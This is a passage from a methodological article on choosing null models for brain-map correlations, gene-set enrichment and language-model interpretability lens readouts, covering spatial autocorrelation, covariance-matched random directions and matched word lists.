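Markello and Misic compared null models on simulated maps in 2021. They made the maps by generating random three-dimensional fields with a chosen smoothness and projecting them onto the cortex, as described in *Simulated data analyses*, another page of their documentation. To test whether a real relation could be detected with a null model, they also made pairs of maps with a correlation of 0.15 and discarded any pair that lost this correlation after smoothing.

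Nulls that ignored autocorrelation did worst. The spatial nulls did better but still gave too many false positives. Koussis and colleagues reported that the spin test and BrainSMASH produced two to ten times the expected rate when maps were very smooth.

Koussis and colleagues then ran a similar test that included eigenstrapping, with 1,000 unrelated pairs at each of seven levels of smoothness, from 0 (none) to 3 (very high). At a nominal rate of 5%, the spin test's false-positive rate was 5.7% for maps with no smoothness, 7.4% at level 2 and at least 12.3% at level 3. BrainSMASH's rate was 29.2% at level 2 and 36.3% at level 3. Eigenstrapping's rate stayed between 2.1% and 5.6% at all seven levels.

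These figures come from the team that developed the method that performed best. They set its number of modes from the known smoothness of the simulated maps, but tuned BrainSMASH by judging its variogram fit by eye, so a different team might find a smaller gap. The gap matters in practice because most real maps fall between about 1 and 2 on a similar scale, according to NiSpace. NiSpace uses Moran randomisation by default and reports that its rate is close to 5% in that range. The *neuromaps* toolbox (Markello, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) offers nine null models and uses a spin test by default for surface maps.

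Surrogates can have too much structure compared with the real data, as well as too little. When NiSpace simulated maps with no autocorrelation, its spatial nulls still produced smooth surrogates, and so gave too many false positives.

The choice of null can determine whether a correlation is significant. Koussis and colleagues correlated the main pattern of gene expression across the cortex with a map summarising which regions are active in different kinds of mental task. The same correlation had a p-value of 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping.

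### Recent criticism of the spin test

Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, investigated why the spin test produces false positives. The false-positive rate was 5% at every level of smoothness when they simulated maps directly on a sphere, but it rose with smoothness when they simulated them on the cortical surface. The false positives therefore come from the projection rather than the rotation. No mapping from a folded surface to a sphere can preserve all distances, so places that were close together on the cortex may end up further apart after a spin. False-positive rates were also higher for maps whose autocorrelation changed more under rotation, with a correlation of 0.76.

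Bazinet and colleagues tried discarding the rotations that distorted distances most. Removing about 77.5% of them brought the false-positive rate down to 5%. Removing more took it below 5%, perhaps because the remaining rotated maps were too similar to the original to sample the null properly. They warn that the right cut-off may be different for other maps. Choosing the cut-off after seeing which one gives a significant result would also be circular.

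All the standard methods have trouble when smoothness varies across the cortex. *Variation in spatial dependencies across the cortical mantle discriminates the functional behaviour* (Leech, Vos De Wael and Váša, 2023) reports that it does vary. Koussis and colleagues tested eigenstrapping on maps with a smooth front half and a rougher back half. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% until the halves differed in smoothness by about 0.7 on the scale they used, then rose.

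In *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that the spin test and BrainSMASH are too conservative when smoothness varies and miss real correlations. They instead resample participants with replacement 500 times, recompute the average maps and their correlation each time, and reject the null if the resulting 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

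The disagreement is largely about what "no relation" means. Bazinet and Koussis count how often a test rejects when two maps arise independently. Wang and colleagues treat the two average maps as fixed, and their null hypothesis is that the maps' correlation is exactly zero. Two independent smooth maps almost never have a correlation of exactly zero, so with enough participants the confidence interval would exclude zero for nearly any pair, including the front-to-back slopes described earlier. Resampling participants tests whether a correlation depends on who was scanned, but researchers usually want to know whether it is larger than unrelated smooth maps would give, which resampling doesn't test.

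### Gene sets, the closest parallel to word lists

Neuroscientists also use brain maps to study groups of genes. Suppose a disorder thins some parts of the cortex more than others. A researcher can compare the map of thinning with the Allen Human Brain Atlas, which records the expression of thousands of genes across the brains of six donors. The researcher correlates the map with each gene's expression pattern, summarises the correlations for a set of genes with a shared function, and tests whether the result is larger than expected by chance.

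This is very close to reading a lens. The brain map is like an activation, each gene is like a token, and the gene set is like the list *sorry*, *loss*, *grief* and *sympathy*. There are two ways to define chance:

- A competitive null keeps the brain map and replaces the gene set with other genes. It tests whether this set matches the map better than other sets do.
- A self-contained null keeps the gene set and replaces the brain map, usually by spinning it. It tests whether the set matches this map better than it matches other maps of similar smoothness.

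Fulcher and colleagues (2021) showed that the conventional competitive null can produce far too many false positives. They ran standard analyses on random brain maps, using categories from the Gene Ontology, a database that groups genes by function. In the preprint, the number of significant findings averaged 875 times what it should have been in mice and 582 times in humans. Some categories were significant for more than 20% of random maps. Categories with higher false-positive rates also appeared more often in published findings, so some of the literature may reflect this bias. The main causes were spatial autocorrelation and co-expression, meaning that genes in the same category tend to have similar expression patterns.

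If n co-expressed genes have an average pairwise correlation of c, the standard deviation of their mean score across random maps is √(1 + (n − 1)c) times what it would be for unrelated genes. For 20 genes with c = 0.1, that factor is 1.7. A two-sided 5% test will then reject for about 25% of random maps if the null consists of unrelated genes, even when the null sets also have 20 genes. Larger sets make this worse. For 200 genes with the same c, the factor is 4.6 and the test rejects for about 67% of random maps.

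#### What each null gets wrong

Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, tested both kinds of null with eight test statistics. They simulated 1,000 brain maps with 34 regions each, chosen to be about as smooth as a set of real maps, and drew 500 random gene sets of 20 to 200 genes from a pool of 6,513. Because the maps and gene sets were random, about 5% of comparisons should have been significant.

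With the competitive null, some gene sets, usually those with high co-expression, were significant for far too many maps. Genes with similar expression have correlations with a map that are all high or all low together, so they don't cancel out as those of unrelated genes do. The problem affected the four statistics that use sign: the mean, the median and two versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures whether a set's genes cluster near one end of the ranking of all genes. Statistics that ignore sign, such as the mean absolute correlation, were much less affected.

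With the self-contained null, each gene set was significant for about 5% of maps, as it should be. But some maps were significant for almost every gene set. When the test statistic was the mean absolute correlation, 72 of the 1,000 maps were significant for more than 80% of the gene sets, and 13 were significant for all 500. These maps tended to have bimodal background correlations, meaning that many genes correlated positively with the map, many correlated negatively, and few were near zero, so almost any handful of genes had a large mean absolute correlation. Spinning the map usually removes this bimodality, so the real map has a larger mean absolute correlation than its surrogates whichever genes the researcher picks.

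Cao and colleagues call both problems false positives, but each null did control the average error rate over what it resampled, which was maps for the self-contained null (given any gene set) and gene sets for the competitive null (given any map). The errors were clustered, however, so an unlucky map can produce 500 significant gene sets, and a researcher who tests only one of them won't find out about the other 499.

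The same could happen with a lens. If an activation gives extreme scores to much of the vocabulary, the grief words may beat a self-contained null, but words about cooking would too. Running the test on a few irrelevant word lists would reveal this.

#### Choosing a statistic and combining the nulls

Cao and colleagues recommend using the mean with self-contained nulls and a statistic that ignores sign, such as the mean absolute correlation, with competitive nulls. The score T for the grief example is a difference between two means, so by their advice it suits a self-contained null. With a competitive null, the similarity of the grief words could distort it.

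Ignoring sign is a drawback for a lens, because a word list that scores far below average would count as much as one that scores far above it. It also doesn't entirely remove the problem. When Cao and colleagues used real gene sets instead of random ones, the combination of large size and high co-expression affected all eight statistics, most strongly those that take account of sign.

Rank-based statistics need particular care. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics were too conservative with the self-contained null, and Cao and colleagues suggest this is because a gene's rank already compares it with all the other genes. The test is then partly competitive, even though its null is self-contained. The rank of *grief* in a lens readout likewise depends on the scores of every other token.

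A more direct way to account for co-expression is to draw surrogate gene sets that are as co-expressed as the real one. This reduced false positives in Cao and colleagues' tests. Drawing only from genes that are especially active in the brain also reduced them, but less consistently.

Researchers can also require a result to pass both nulls, which is a demanding standard. *Statistical testing in transcriptomic neuroimaging studies* (2021) found that fewer than 5% of the associations from ordinary linear regression were specific both to the brain map's spatial pattern and to the genes in question. Cao and colleagues caution that requiring both may discard real effects. They also tried a combined null that changed the map and the genes at once, but it had the weaknesses of both separate nulls, so the two tests have to be run separately.

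### Translating brain maps into activations

| Neuroimaging | Reading a lens |
|---|---|
| Brain map | Activation |
| Brain region | One coordinate of the residual stream |
| A gene's expression pattern | A token's J-lens vector |
| Correlation between a gene and the map | A token's score |
| Gene set | Word list |
| Co-expression | Similarity between the words' J-lens vectors |
| Spatial autocorrelation | Anisotropy of activations |
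| Self-contained null: spin the map | Replace the activation |
| Competitive null: draw other genes | Draw other words |
| Bimodal background correlations | Extreme scores across much of the vocabulary |

The analogy between autocorrelation and anisotropy is looser than the others. Both leave a vector with far fewer independent entries than it has in total, so chance similarities are larger than the number of entries suggests. But unlike brain regions, the coordinates of the residual stream have no positions, so there is no sphere to rotate and no distance from which to compute a variogram.

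The spin test keeps neighbouring brain regions together, so it roughly preserves the map's smoothness. Rotating an activation at random gives an isotropic vector of the same length, which destroys the anisotropy of the activations. This is closer to shuffling brain regions, so it would be a mistake if the aim were to copy the spin test.

Moran randomisation and eigenstrapping carry over better to activations, because they only need a set of patterns and the amount of variation along each one. The patterns could be the directions in which a large sample of real activations varies most. A sample is necessary because one activation doesn't show how activations vary, whereas the smoothness of a brain map can be estimated from that map alone. If only two or three of these directions account for most of an activation, flipping signs along them could fail, as it does for very smooth maps.

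However, the lens researcher has less measurement error to deal with. The gene expression data come from six donors and are noisy enough that Cao and colleagues excluded genes whose patterns differed too much between donors. W_U is known exactly, so the similarity between two of its rows has no measurement error. J-lens vectors are slightly less certain because J is an average over a sample of prompts, but adding more prompts reduces this uncertainty.

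The biggest advantage interpretability researchers have is that they can rerun a network with one thing changed and everything else the same. Neuroscientists can't rescan a person that way, which is partly why they need artificial maps. In the grief example, a researcher can run the message about the phone that died and read the activation at the same full stop. That surrogate is a real activation, so it has realistic anisotropy without anyone having to model it.

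## Random directions: which kind to draw

Researchers can make a surrogate activation by rerunning a prompt with one thing changed, but they also apply lenses to vectors that no single prompt produced. A common example is a concept vector, a direction meant to represent a concept and often computed as the difference between two average activations. For such vectors, and for quick checks on activations, researchers usually use a random direction as the surrogate.

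"Random" can mean several things, and each version keeps a different amount of the structure of real activations.

| Surrogate | What it keeps | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | The number of dimensions | Every direction is equally likely |
| Norm-matched | The real vector's length as well | Every direction is equally likely at this length |
| Covariance-matched | The mean and covariance of real activations | The vector is a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance |
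| Band rotation | How much of the vector lies in high- and low-variance directions | Among directions of similar variance, all are equally likely |
| Relabelled difference | The examples and the subtraction | The labels make no difference to the activations |

The nulls tend to get harder to beat from the top of the table to the bottom, but there are exceptions.

### Isotropic directions

Filling a vector with independent draws from a standard normal distribution gives an isotropic direction. Rescaling it to the length of the real vector matches the norm too. In 4,096 dimensions, the random vector's length is about 64 and varies by about 1%, so for a given real vector, rescaling multiplies every draw by nearly the same factor. Rankings and cosines don't depend on length, so the two nulls give the same results for most lens readouts. Length matters more when researchers add a direction to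 an activation to change the model's behavior, because a longer vector has a larger effect.

Isotropic directions are a weak baseline, since many directions with no special meaning can outperform them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared five sets of 50 directions in four open models. One set contained the leading right singular vectors of J, which are the input directions that J amplifies most, not the J-lens vectors of particular tokens. The baselines were isotropic Gaussian directions, the top principal components (along which activations vary most) and two sets that take account of token order. Slow feature analysis finds directions along which activations change least from one token to the next, and dynamical components analysis finds those along which past activations best predict later ones. For each direction, they made a small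 change to a middle-layer activation and measured the average size of the effect on the last layer over the next 128 tokens, as well as how consistent the effect was across tokens and contexts.

The J-lens directions were more consistent than random directions in all four models. This is partly expected, because the product of the three measures equals the factor by which J stretches a direction, and the top singular vector is the direction that J stretches most. J was fitted on Wikipedia text, but the advantage also held on news, dialogue, poems, contracts and recipes, which is more informative. However, having a larger effect than random directions is not specific to the J-lens. Principal components also had much larger effects than random directions, and in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions after the fifth.

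### Effective dimension

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random isotropic direction and a fixed vector has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the formula. A cosine of 0.08 between a concept vector and the J-lens vector for *grief* is therefore about five standard deviations from zero. A random isotropic direction would have a cosine that high about three times in ten million.

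Real vectors don't spread equally over 4,096 dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions they effectively use. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix,

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The participation ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. It is sensitive to the largest variances, so if one direction has half the total variance, the ratio can't exceed 4.

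The cosine between two independent vectors with mean zero and the same covariance has a standard deviation of roughly one over the square root of the covariance's participation ratio. If the ratio is 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, and about 42% of random pairs would have a cosine at least as far from zero as 0.08.

This calculation assumes that both vectors have the same unequal spread. For a fixed J-lens vector v, scaled to length 1, the variance of its cosine with a random activation is instead about

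vᵀ Σ v / tr(Σ),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations and tr(Σ) is their total variance. If activations vary ten times as much along v as along an average direction, the standard deviation is 0.049 and a cosine of 0.08 is unremarkable. If they vary a tenth as much, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the same cosine is 16 standard deviations from zero. Matching the covariance can therefore make a null easier to beat than the isotropic one.

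Concept vectors may often lie more in low-variance directions than random vectors do. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) measured how concept vectors for 27 concepts in 17 models were spread over the eigenvectors of the unembedding rows' covariance. They ranked the eigenvectors from most to least variance and counted how many they needed to cover half of each concept vector's squared length. On average, those eigenvectors held 92.6% of the variance, against 75.8% for random vectors. The gap varied a lot between models and was almost nil in Llama-3.2-3B. These eigenvectors are for W_U rather than for activations, so a researcher using a lens should calculate vᵀΣv directly.

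### Covariance-matched directions

To draw a covariance-matched surrogate, collect activations from the same layer and kind of token, estimate their mean μ and covariance Σ, and compute

h* = μ + Σ^{1/2} z,

where z is an isotropic Gaussian vector. The mean gives every surrogate the fixed ranking of words that real activations share. When the real vector is a difference between activations, leave μ out, because the subtraction has already removed it.

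For the grief example, this null hardly needs simulation. T compares log-probabilities, and softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the constant cancels. At a single layer, T is therefore ⟨w, h⟩/r, where w is the average J-lens vector of the grief words minus that of the control words, and r is the root-mean-square size of J h. If r doesn't vary much, T has mean ⟨w, μ⟩/r and variance wᵀΣw/r² under the null.

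One weakness of the covariance-matched Gaussian null is that real activations aren't Gaussian. Their outlier dimensions can take values that a normal distribution would almost never produce. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) uses this null alongside one that shuffles each coordinate's values separately. The shuffle keeps each coordinate's distribution, including its extremes, but destroys the covariance that the Gaussian null keeps. A result that beats both nulls could still come from extreme values and covariance in combination, since neither null keeps both.

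Σ is also hard to estimate, because in 4,096 dimensions it has more than eight million distinct entries. An estimate from 1,000 activations has variance in at most 999 directions, and its participation ratio would be about 800 even if the true variances were all equal. Researchers can shrink the estimate towards equal variances, but *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* points out that the surrogates then become more isotropic than the data, which biases the test one way or the other depending on the statistic. The simplest remedy is to use many more activations than dimensions.

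The same study cites Theiler and Prichard's result that drawing surrogates from a fitted distribution is strictly valid only if the test statistic has the same null distribution whatever the true mean and covariance are. T doesn't meet this condition, because its variance depends on Σ. Subtracting its null mean and dividing by its null standard deviation brings it much closer to doing so.

Some researchers transform the data instead. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) whitens word embeddings before testing whether two sets of words are associated, because high-variance directions can otherwise dominate the cosines. Whitening an activation and then drawing isotropic surrogates is equivalent to covariance matching if the researcher also multiplies the J-lens vectors by Σ^{1/2}, which keeps the scores the same. Whitening the J-lens vectors as well changes the scores and is therefore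 a different test.

### Keeping the variances but not the directions

Acharya and colleagues used a null that keeps the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix and replaces its eigenvectors with random ones. They were testing a method for carrying a concept vector from one language to another. The method whitens each language's space, rotates one onto the other, and then reverses the whitening for the target language. If the covariance describes something meaningful about concepts, the real eigenvectors should work better than random ones.

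They compared two versions of the method, one with the real covariance and one with random eigenvectors in the covariance, against a plain rotation in 68 combinations of model and language pair. The real covariance beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and the version with random eigenvectors did so 51.0% of the time (p = 0.95 for the difference). The average gain in cosine was about 0.001 for both versions, so there was hardly any benefit. They attribute any benefit to the eigenvalues, which damp the high-variance directions.

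This null suits tests that depend on the whole covariance matrix. It is not useful for reading a single vector, because drawing new random eigenvectors for each surrogate makes every direction equally likely, which is the same as the isotropic null.

### Rotation within bands

A covariance-matched surrogate resembles a typical activation, but the activation under test may be unusual, for example because it has an exceptionally large component in low-variance directions. Band rotation preserves the size of that component. It is the counterpart of the eigenmode rotation that Koussis and colleagues used for brain maps.

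The researcher sorts the eigenvectors of Σ by variance and groups those with similar variances into bands. Within each band, the surrogate gets a random direction but keeps the length of the real activation's component there. Adding the components together and restoring the mean gives the surrogate. If w_b and h_b are the parts of w and h − μ in band b, which contains n_b eigenvectors, then ⟨w, h*⟩ has variance

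Σ_b |w_b|² |h_b|² / n_b.

The null hypothesis is that rotations within bands don't change the distribution of activations. If that is true, and the bands come from separate data, the p-value is valid even if activations aren't Gaussian.

The results depend on the width of the bands. A single band containing every eigenvector reproduces the norm-matched isotropic null, apart from the mean. With one eigenvector per band, the only possible change is a sign flip. The top few eigenvectors often have such different variances that each needs its own band. If they account for most of an activation, there will be too few distinct surrogates, as with Moran randomisation on very smooth brain maps. Researchers should choose two or three band widths in advance and report the results for each.

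### Relabelled examples

If a concept vector is the difference between two averages, its surrogates should be computed the same way. Suppose a researcher averages the full-stop activations from 50 messages about bereavement and subtracts the average from 50 other messages. To make a surrogate, the researcher shuffles the 100 labels and recomputes the difference. If the messages come in matched pairs, the researcher instead swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs.

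The pairing matters because, as Acharya and colleagues point out, subtracting similar activations cancels the high-variance components they share. Surrogates drawn from the covariance of whole activations would have too much variance in those components, whereas swapping labels within pairs keeps the cancellation.

Relabelling tests whether the labels make any difference, which is a broader question than whether the vector represents grief. If the bereavement messages are also longer or more polite than the others, the real vector may beat the surrogates for that reason. A vector fitted in the same way for a concept that should be irrelevant is therefore a useful additional baseline.

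In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent who did what to whom. They fitted a direction for a person's role in a sentence, such as whether the doctor treated someone or received treatment, and added it to the activation. They compared the result with three controls of equal length: a random direction, a direction fitted with scrambled labels, and the role direction of a person who didn't appear in the sentence.

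In Gemma-3-12B, adding the real direction changed the log-odds of the model's answer by 0.94 one way and 0.99 the other, while a random direction changed them by only 0.01. But the main question was whether the direction altered the model's distinction between the two roles, beyond making one name a more likely answer. On that measure, the control, an absent person's direction, did about as much as the real one. At three strengths in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the real direction's effect was 0.83, 1.01 and 0.84 times the control's. A random direction would have been a poor control because it barely affects the answer.

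One of the study's fitting methods averages gradients over both roles without using the labels, so shuffling the labels would have reproduced the real direction every time. For the scrambled-label control, the researchers instead flipped the signs of randomly chosen gradients. The study's negative result is less secure than its controls suggest, because a separate check that the edits were strong enough failed in all three models.

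### When a strict null removes real signal

One objection to the stricter nulls is that the covariance of activations reflects what the activations represent. If activations vary a lot along a direction because some texts are about death and others aren't, covariance-matched surrogates will vary along it too, and the real activation will look ordinary because the null contains the effect.

The size of this problem depends on the sample. If a fraction q of the texts concern bereavement, and δ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, then

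Σ = Σ_within + q(1 − q) δδᵀ,

where Σ_within is the average covariance inside the groups. In a sample that is half about bereavement, the last term is δδᵀ/4, which could be large. If one text in a thousand is about bereavement, it is about δδᵀ/1,000. Researchers can therefore avoid much of the problem by estimating Σ from ordinary text, or by subtracting each group's mean first.

Shuffling labels has the same problem, since with equal groups the surrogate differences follow the covariance of the pooled examples, including the δδᵀ/4 term. A larger sample makes the surrogates shorter but doesn't change how their directions are distributed, so it doesn't remove the contamination from cosines and ranks, which ignore length. The inner product ⟨w, d⟩ between w and the difference vector d depends on length, so its spread under the null shrinks as the sample grows, while its real value approaches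 ⟨w, δ⟩. A researcher testing a difference vector should therefore use this inner product, computed before the lens's normalisation discards the length.

A sample's covariance reflects content even if the sample never mentions bereavement. Acharya and colleagues found that in six of eight models, parts of speech were easier to read from the top 10% of W_U's eigenvectors by variance than from the bottom 10%. The two exceptions were both Qwen 2.5 models. A researcher looking for grief would probably accept grammar as background, but one studying grammar would lose the effect of interest. Similarly, sadness belongs in the null if the claim is that the activation represents bereavement in particular, but not if the claim is only that it represents the user's mood.

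### How many J-lens vectors are active at once

The choice of random directions also affects estimates of how much a model represents at once. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they typically span the whole residual stream, so nearly any activation can be written as a weighted sum of enough of them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* therefore defines the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to it.

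Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active by building up an approximation to each activation, adding J-lens vectors one at a time. Even an irrelevant vector usually reduces the error a little, so they used random directions as a control. Their estimate is the number of vectors at which the next J-lens vector reduces the error less than the control does. The estimate was near zero in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers and then rose to a median of about 25. That many J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the control explained.

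The paper describes the control only as a set of random directions of the same size. Neither the main text nor the appendices specify the distribution, or whether "size" means the number of tokens in the vocabulary or the number of vectors in the approximation. The team's other experiments don't show which distribution was used, because they variously use isotropic directions, a covariance-matched baseline and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors.

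The number of random directions to choose from makes a large difference. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 25 isotropic directions chosen without reference to the activation would explain 0.6% of its squared length, while the best 25 out of 50,000 would explain nearly 8%. If the control had only 25 directions, about seven percentage points of the J-lens vectors' advantage would come from selection alone. The team probably did give the control an equally large choice. Otherwise, J-lens vectors picked from a whole vocabulary should have kept outperforming the random directions long after the 25th.

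The distribution the random directions are drawn from matters at least as much. If they had the same covariance as the activations, and that covariance had a participation ratio of 100, the best match among 50,000 directions would have a cosine of roughly 0.4 with a typical activation. That one direction would explain about 16% of the activation's squared length, so the estimated number of active J-lens vectors could fall to nearly zero.

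A rotated copy of the J-lens vectors would probably push the estimate the other way. Rotation keeps the angles between the vectors, so the vectors for related words still overlap. Once the approximation includes *grief*, adding *sympathy* helps less than adding an unrelated direction would. The rotated copy therefore offers less variety than 50,000 independent directions and should explain less of the activation. It is the more natural control for testing whether the J-lens vectors line up with activations better than chance, because it changes only their orientation. Still, the figure of 25 is best read as an estimate relative to one unspecified control.

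The J-space could still be important even if it explained less of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions J favours can explain almost none or almost all of the variance in activations. In their example, changes along one direction have the same effect in every context, so averaging preserves that effect. The effect of changes along the other direction switches sign from context to context, so it averages out. This happens however much activations vary along each direction.

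Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the readout's top 25 at one or more layers in the middle band, and only one or two appeared at any single layer. When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read only the first few.

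### Random subspaces

Dawlah and colleagues also tested whether the J-space distinguishes sentences that contain the same words, such as "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor". They trained linear probes to identify a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Each probe used the whole activation, its J-space component (built from 16 J-lens vectors), or the remainder. The control was the activation's projection onto a random 16-dimensional subspace.

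| Probe input | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Activation without its J-space component | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The random subspace did better than the J-space in every model, but only by 0.016 in the two Gemma models. In a separate check on Gemma-3-12B, accuracy varied by 0.017 across five random subspaces, so a gap that small could depend on which random subspace was drawn. The safer conclusion is that the J-space was no better than a random subspace. More flexible probes didn't change this.

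A random subspace picks up a little of everything in the activation, including roles, because each of its 16 coordinates mixes all the coordinates of the residual stream. The comparison therefore tests whether the J-space carries more information about roles than a random subspace of the same rank.

The comparison may also favour the random slice. The team used the same random subspace for every sentence, so its coordinates always meant the same thing, whereas the J-lens vectors in the approximation could change from sentence to sentence. Repeating the approximation with a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors would remove this difference.

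Another result suggests that probe accuracy is an imperfect measure of information here. The team read the activation at the person's own token and tested the probes on an unfamiliar pair of people. Probes on the random subspace reached an accuracy of 0.713 in one model, while probes on the whole activation never exceeded 0.644. A subspace can't contain more information than the activation it came from, so the probe must have generalised better from fewer coordinates.

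In a final experiment, Dawlah and colleagues compared removing the activation's components along its ten most active J-lens vectors with removing a random ten-dimensional subspace. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the J-lens components at the person's token cut accuracy on roles from 0.990 to 0.740 and harmed a recall task far less. Removing the random subspace did almost no specific damage. The two edits changed the activation by similar amounts, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

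In Qwen3.6-27B, by contrast, the J-lens edit was about five times as large as the random one, though both removed ten dimensions. The larger edit did no specific damage to roles, so the mismatch doesn't weaken that negative result. If it had done damage, the control couldn't have ruled out size as the cause. Experiments that remove a subspace should therefore match the size of the edit as well as the number of dimensions.

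## Random word lists: matching words on frequency, length and similarity

The surrogates in the previous section replaced the activation, whereas a competitive null replaces the words *sorry*, *loss*, *grief* and *sympathy* with other lists of four words. If the lens gives higher scores to common words, or to words with long J-lens vectors, surrogate lists with the same properties will get the same boost as the grief words.

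### How to build matched lists

The researcher fixes the concept's word list before seeing any readout, because a list taken from the top of the readout would score higher than almost any random list. The list should specify exact tokens, since a vocabulary often has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space or a capital letter. The researcher then sorts the vocabulary into bins by properties that could affect a word's score regardless of its meaning.

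| Property | Why it matters | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Lenses often favour common tokens | Count tokens in text similar to the prompts |
| Length of the J-lens vector | Longer vectors give more extreme scores | Compute it at the layer in use |
| Number of characters | Short tokens are often fragments of words | Count them |
| Leading space and capitals | Some directions separate tokens by these alone | Read them off the token |
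| Script | A multilingual vocabulary has many tokens unlike any English word | Sort tokens into Latin, Chinese, Cyrillic and so on |

Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, show why matching on leading spaces matters. They studied GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions, called features, out of a large set. Some features raised the scores of about half the vocabulary and lowered the rest, depending on whether a token began with a space or a capital letter. Only about two-thirds of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space, so on some of these features a list of ordinary words with leading spaces would score higher than lists drawn from the whole vocabulary, whatever the words meant.

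Matching on vector length requires narrow bins. A word whose vector is 10% longer than its surrogates' will pass a one-sided 5% threshold for about 7% of random directions. That is tolerable, but larger differences soon raise the rate too far.

Matching on many properties can leave some bins almost empty. Five levels of frequency, five of vector length, three of character length, and two each for leading space, capitals and script make 600 bins. GPT-2's vocabulary would average 84 tokens per bin, but some bins would contain only the concept's own word. The researcher can either widen those bins or match exactly on leading space and script, then draw from the tokens closest in frequency and vector length.

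For each word on the real list, the researcher draws a token from the same bin, leaving out the concept's own words, and repeats this to make, say, 999 lists. The p-value depends on how many of these lists have a mean score at least as high as the real list's. The control words in the test statistic T don't affect the p-value, because the activation is the same for every list and subtracting the control words' mean shifts all the scores equally.

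The null hypothesis depends on the pool from which the random words are drawn. If the pool is all English words, a small p-value means the grief words score higher than ordinary words of similar frequency and form. If the pool is emotion words, a small p-value means the grief words score higher than other emotion words, which is stronger evidence for grief in particular.

### Similar words need similar surrogates

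The grief words resemble one another, but four tokens drawn from separate bins usually don't. This is a serious flaw in lists built this way, because the grief words will score higher than the surrogates too often at full stops that have nothing to do with grief. Co-expression causes the same problem for gene sets.

Suppose a list has m words, each word's score has variance σ² across activations, and the average correlation between two words' scores is ρ. The sum of the scores has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of the mean is

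(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in square brackets is the variance inflation factor, which is the square of the factor given earlier for co-expressed genes. For 20 words with ρ = 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8.

If the mean score of 20 bereavement words is three standard deviations above the average for matched lists, then z = 3 and the one-sided p-value is 0.001. But the correct standard deviation is √4.8, or 2.19, times as large, so the corrected z is 1.37 and the p-value is 0.085. Without the correction, a 5% test would reject the null hypothesis for about 23% of activations that have no connection with bereavement.

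The 20 words provide about as much evidence as 20/4.8, or 4.2, independent words. Adding more words hardly helps, because with an average correlation of ρ = 0.2 the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ = 5. In *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, a set of 1,538 gene transcripts with an average correlation of 0.185 provided only as much evidence as 5.4 independent transcripts.

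Testing more prompts is more useful. If nine independent prompts each gave a corrected z of 1.37, the combined z would be 4.1. This assumes that the bereavement words don't also score above their matches on ordinary prompts, which the researcher should check.

#### Correcting the variance

The gene-set test CAMERA builds this factor into its statistic. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the formula, which for a list of m words from a vocabulary of V tokens is

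(mean score on the list − mean score off it) / (s √(VIF/m + 1/(V − m))),

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the scores and VIF is the variance inflation factor. With a large vocabulary, the second term under the square root is negligible.

CAMERA assumes that all the scores have equal variance. According to *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression*, this assumption is false for most gene sets, and violating it can greatly affect the number of false positives. The assumption is also false for words whose J-lens vectors differ in length.

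A lens researcher can avoid the assumption by scoring the list on several thousand ordinary activations, subtracting the matched pool's average score for each activation, and measuring how much the list's mean varies. The subtraction is needed because anything that raises all words equally also raises the surrogates. The resulting variance accounts for both unequal lengths and correlations.

#### Matching the similarity

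The alternative is to make the words in each random list as similar to one another as the words in the real list are. Matching this way reduced false positives in Cao and colleagues' tests on gene sets. A stricter threshold isn't enough, because *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* found that correlation within gene sets produced false positives even after a Bonferroni correction, which tightens the threshold in proportion to the number of tests.

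For a lens, the researcher could build each surrogate list by drawing a token at random from the same bin as *grief* and adding its near neighbours until the list is as correlated as the real one. Ideally, the same rule would also produce the real list, starting from *grief*, so that only the starting word differs. Some surrogates would be lists of weather words or legal terms. The test would show whether grief words score higher than other groups of related words, which is closer to the original claim.

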